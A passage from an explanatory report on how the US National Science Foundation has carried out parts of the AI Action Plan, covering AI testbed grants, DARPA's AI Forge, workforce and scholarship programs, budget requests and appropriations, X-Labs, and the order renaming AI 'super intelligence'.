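A planning grant pays a team to design a testbed and assemble partners, and the team could then apply for money to build it. NSF has archived the call for planning grants and does not appear to have opened a competition for the full testbeds yet. The Department of Energy, NSF's partner on this task, does not appear to be involved in the grants, which NSF described as a joint effort of two of its own directorates.

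NSF has a much larger investment in automated laboratories, which it had grouped with the AI testbeds before the plan came out, as parts of one effort to build "test platforms". But the laboratories are mainly meant to run scientific experiments. They might show whether an AI system can plan good chemistry experiments, but they would be little help in testing whether one is safe to use in a hospital, the sort of setting the plan had in mind.

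The hackathon was meant to have academics probe AI systems for weaknesses, but none of the five bodies assigned to it appears to have announced a date, host or prize. Teams at a Pitch Day present research proposals and do not test any systems, so it is not a substitute for the hackathon.

### Should national security set the agenda?

DARPA's main argument for the national-security framing is that it directs money to neglected problems. Military and intelligence users need AI that works with old equipment and meets strict certification rules. DARPA says these problems remain underfunded because solving them brings companies little immediate profit.

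This is more convincing for some challenges than for others. AI companies already study interpretability, and businesses that use AI agents want to know why the agents fail. But few commercial customers would pay for proof that a model can withstand attacks by a determined foreign military.

The second argument is about access. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, said that some research is difficult to do without both the scale of a frontier company and the depth of a university. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, similarly argued for connecting companies and universities with the intelligence agencies' practical problems. If AI Forge does give academics frontier models and enough computing to study them, it will offer something an ordinary NSF grant usually can't. The terms so far provide for cloud access, but there are no projects yet, so it isn't clear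 how much of a commercial model's internals university teams will be allowed to examine.

The idea also had support outside government. Brandie Nonnecke of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the idea when the plan came out and, in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, called the opacity of AI models a serious national security risk. A month before the plan, Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, had urged more research on similar problems on the broader grounds that businesses and government agencies will need to trust AI before they can benefit from it.

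The sharpest criticism concerns military priorities. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, which speeds up military adoption while lowering the standard of safety. It says AI models should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical and defense systems. This paper predates AI Forge, but the program addresses the paper's criticism in one respect, because several challenges call for evidence good enough for the officials who certify military systems.

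But one of the June challenges is an example of what the paper warns about. It concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the model bad data. DARPA's stated premise is that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make the technique secure. A team that suspected the risks were greater would have trouble fitting its project to that challenge, but could propose to study the question under ordinary merit review.

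Another objection is that the effort is too small. Five days after the plan's release, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and NSF as a start that "lacks the urgency and scale this issue demands", and called for a dedicated national effort centred on interpretability. AI Forge took ten months to launch and no awards have been announced since, which partly supports the complaint about urgency.

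These critics wrote before the terms of a Project Venture were known, and those terms raise other problems. Twelve months is enough to extend a promising method or build a prototype, but a doctoral student needs several years of support, and a team starting on a hard theoretical question may have nothing to demonstrate by the deadline. The citizenship rule also excludes some capable leaders, such as a new professor on a work visa, who could have led a project under the old safety program. Such restrictions are easier to defend for classified work than for unclassified research whose results anyone will be able to download.

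## Workforce programs and NSF's changing priorities and budget

Under the plan's workforce tasks, NSF was to redirect existing education money toward AI skills and toward training for trades, such as electricians and cooling technicians for data centers. Most of the visible progress has been on AI skills, and most of it has come from adding AI to older programs.

### Scholarships, a school contest and technical training

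The clearest example is a scholarship program for future government cybersecurity staff, which NSF has run since 2001. In its 2026 call for proposals, NSF renamed the program from CyberCorps to CyberAICorps and widened its subject to include the use of AI in cyber defense and the security of AI systems. Universities win the grants and give scholarships to their students. In return, the students commit to an AI or cybersecurity job in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted, according to MeriTalk.

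On 28 July 2026 NSF announced the first awards under the new name, to 14 universities. The funded projects reflect the wider scope. Vanderbilt's, for example, is about secure and trustworthy AI, and the University of Central Florida's covers AI in space and defense. NSF did not publish a total or say how many students will get scholarships. Its call allowed $300,000 to $2.5 million per award, so the 14 awards should total between $4 million and $35 million.

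NSF has a much smaller part in the Presidential AI Challenge, a national contest for schoolchildren and teachers. The contest belongs to an AI education initiative that Trump began by executive order in April 2025, three months before the plan. NSF offered up to $25,000 each to holders of its education grants who would mentor teams, and hoped to support about 100 teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Offers Supplemental Funding to Support K–12 AI Teams for Presidential Challenge*. It made 40 awards worth close to $1 million in total, some of which supported several teams.

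Seventeen of the teams advanced at the state level, and one became a national champion. Its leader, Carrie Robledo, teaches second grade in North Carolina. Her students trained a simple Google tool to identify insects, looked at its mistakes and improved the training data. This exercise is a good introduction to machine learning, but 40 small awards reach very few of the country's schools.

AI-Ready America, a program for adults, aims to give individuals, local communities and businesses practical experience with AI. Companies and charities contribute alongside NSF. The program appears in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) but not in the AI chapter of the previous year's request, which NSF wrote before the plan, so it is probably newer than that request.

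NSF's closest match to the training for trades is the National Network for Microelectronics Education, which trains technicians, engineers and others to design and make computer chips. Its money comes from a $200 million workforce fund that Congress created in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Another NSF program has helped Valencia College in Florida start the state's first associate degree in semiconductor engineering technology. Neither program is meant to train data center workers, though some of the students could end up in those jobs.

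While NSF was adding AI to its education programs, the administration was asking Congress to shrink them. The budget request of April 2026 compares fiscal year 2025 with what NSF would do in fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027:

| | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps scholarships | $72 million | $22 million | −70% |
| Noyce scholarships for future science and math teachers | $58 million | $18 million | −69% |
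| Graduate Research Fellowships | $433 million | $247 million | −43% |
| Schoolchildren taking part in NSF programs | 131,900 | 41,200 | −69% |
| Schoolteachers taking part | 37,000 | 8,600 | −77% |
| Undergraduates taking part | 30,700 | 8,300 | −73% |

In February 2026, NSF invited universities to apply for its expanded cybersecurity scholarship program. Two months later, the administration proposed cutting the program's budget by 70%, in a budget request that still uses the program's old name.

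### What the president requested and what Congress provided

President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The requests for 2024 and 2025 in this table came from President Biden.

| Fiscal year | Requested for NSF | Provided by Congress | Requested for AI | NSF's planned AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.35 billion | $9.06 billion | – | $636 million |
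| 2025 | $10.18 billion | $8.83 billion | – | $965 million |
| 2026 | $3.90 billion | $8.75 billion | $655 million | Undecided in April 2026 |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7.00 billion in a House committee bill | $655 million | – |

Congress had also approved $234 million for research facilities in 2025. NSF could not spend it because the White House left it out of a required emergency designation. The 2027 request includes $900 million, outside the annual appropriation, for an Antarctic research ship.

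For 2026, Congress rejected the big cut and kept NSF's main research account at the previous year's $7.18 billion. But it cut the education account, which matters most for the workforce tasks, by a fifth, from $1.17 billion to $938 million. It also cut the account that pays for NSF's staff and running costs by about a fifth, to $355 million, the amount the president had requested.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill in May 2026 by a vote of 32 to 28. The American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the bill would cut NSF by 20% and fold the education account into the research account. The merger would leave education programs without guaranteed funding of their own. The Senate's subcommittees were still drafting their version that month, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS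 Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

The common claim that the administration protected AI while cutting everything else was roughly true of its first request. NSF's AI chapter for 2026, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed 3% more for AI than NSF had planned in 2024, while the agency's total budget would have fallen by 57%.

But the request would also have shifted AI money between fields. NSF's computing directorate, which provided more than half of that money in 2024, would have had 17% less to spend on AI. Biology's AI budget would have risen from $20 million to $50 million, and that of the main geosciences programs from $2 million to $24 million. So the administration mostly favored using AI in other sciences over research into AI itself.

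The second request is harder to describe as protecting AI. It includes the same $655.23 million for AI as the first, which would be 32% less than the $965 million NSF had planned to spend in 2025. That is still a smaller cut than the 55% proposed for the agency as a whole. Some of the 2025 increase may come from how NSF counts AI spending, since its AI total overlaps with its totals for other topics.

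### Grants, staff and leadership

NSF was slow to award its appropriated funds in 2026. By April, awards were behind in every directorate, according to *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) in the American Physical Society's APS News. New grants and renewals that need full peer review were especially low. NSF and the National Institutes of Health were both making awards even more slowly than in fiscal 2025, when thousands of grants were canceled. NSF's smaller budget for staff may partly explain its delays.

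Under the 2027 budget request, NSF estimates that it would make 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in 2025, and that the success rate would drop from 19% to 8%. The average research grant would be slightly larger and last slightly longer.

NSF had no permanent director during these changes. *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, noted the recent removal of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. The House subcommittee still gave the board a $50,000 increase.

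The 2027 budget request would close the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which had $150 million in 2025. Its staff would move to other parts of NSF, along with continuing grants that match the administration's priorities, such as those in cognitive science. In the fall of 2026, NSF still listed the directorate on its website. NSF also says there that it studies the economic and social effects of widespread AI use. Much of that research needs economists and sociologists, so closing the directorate would make it harder.

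The request also proposes changes to how NSF chooses grants. A new Metascience Unit would test faster grants, longer grants, and "golden tickets", which typically let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. These experiments would take place within merit review. Two newer NSF programs, AI Forge and X-Labs, depart much further from the agency's usual grants.

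### The Genesis Mission

Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The department, OSTP and the national laboratories are to work with companies to share federal datasets, supercomputers and scientific facilities, according to Stancy (2025). NSF joined as a partner.

NSF's contribution to the mission is partly existing work under a new label. The automated laboratories it counts toward the mission were in preparation before the order, and NSF justifies them in its 2027 budget request by citing the AI Action Plan. The new label probably makes little difference to researchers at those laboratories.

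Other parts affect what NSF will pay for. The agency intends to fund extremely large datasets for training AI systems in many fields of science. New money for the AI Research Institutes would go to AI for science and to combinations of AI and quantum technology. This continues the shift in the 2026 request toward AI as a tool for other sciences. A university group that wants to study why language models fail would have to look elsewhere, though NSF's plans for 2027 still include basic research on interpretability, control and robustness.

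### X-Labs

X-Labs is a bigger change in how NSF spends money. In May 2026 NSF announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who work full time on one technical problem. It first presented the idea in December 2025 as Tech Labs.

NSF wants an X-Lab to produce technology that private investors would be willing to develop further, whereas a normal NSF grant mostly leads to papers and data. An X-Lab gets its money in stages as it reaches agreed milestones. NSF pays through "other transaction" agreements, which resemble contracts and are exempt from the standard rules for its grants. Rebecca Chmiel, an NSF program director, told AIP's science policy news service that the agreements give teams more flexibility and less paperwork.

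When the program was still Tech Labs, Chmiel also said that NSF would pick two to four teams per topic for a nine-month first phase, then keep one or two of them. That lets NSF see a team at work before committing most of the money. As with AI Forge's one-year projects, the drawback is that a slow but important idea may produce few results in time.

The AI Action Plan recommends long-term agreements with "focused research organizations", independent teams set up to solve one scientific problem, and with similar bodies that use AI and other new technologies. This recommendation fits X-Labs well, although it doesn't name NSF. X-Labs has a wider scope. Of the five topics NSF had announced by December 2026, one is mainly about AI: "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". Another, on scientific instruments, includes imaging that relies on AI. The other three are quantum systems, the physical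 limits of computing, and "From Sequence to Function". NSF's page for the program did not name any winners.

Spread evenly, the $1.5 billion for X-Labs over ten years is $150 million a year. The technology directorate, which runs the program, had $618 million in 2025, but the administration requested only $350 million for 2027. At that level, X-Labs would use more than 40% of the directorate's budget, leaving much less for its other programs, such as the regional partnerships and the AI testbeds.

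### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Executive Order 14434 changed the terminology NSF uses but not its spending. The order, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. In an online poll before the signing, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

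Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Michael Kratsios had 60 days, until late November, to draft a new definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the one in the law.

The government now also uses "superintelligence" for a program that sorts photographs of insects. This can confuse readers, because researchers have long used the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

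NSF has only partly made the change. On its main AI page, now titled "Super Intelligence", NSF says it has funded super intelligence research since the early 1960s. The page links to the National AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research Resource, which have kept their names, and its "Find funding in SI" button runs a search for "artificial intelligence". For now, researchers looking for grants may need to search for both terms.

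### Did AI gain at the expense of other research?

Critics of the cuts say AI makes NSF's broader work more important. The Association of American Universities argues that as AI spreads, the country will need more of the research, science education and training that NSF funds. A coalition of research supporters told Congress that even the $8.75 billion for 2026 was far below what the country needs. Raj Korpan had objected to the plan on similar grounds.

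The administration replies that money is tight and NSF should concentrate on what matters most to the country. In its 2027 request, NSF calls the result "a carefully chosen portfolio", with AI and quantum technology at the top. Kratsios adds that X-Labs can take on problems that are hard to pursue in conventional university and company laboratories. NSF also argues that its funding attracts other money. It put $135 million into nine regional partnerships over two years, and companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments committed more than $1.5 billion to match it.

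This has some merit. Some problems need a full-time team, and a professor with three graduate students and a three-year grant would struggle to build a new scientific instrument. Outside partners can also pay for a lot of applied work.

But the reply leaves out where the people and ideas come from. NSF supported about 40,200 graduate students in 2025 and would support 13,000 under the 2027 request. Some of the students no longer supported would have become the AI researchers the plan calls for, and a company has little reason to pay for a doctorate when the graduate may go to work for a competitor.

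One of the request's examples also supports the critics' argument. NSF credits years of basic research on plasma, a form of electrically charged matter, with improving the machines that etch computer chips, yet the request would cut the directorate responsible for physics by two-thirds.
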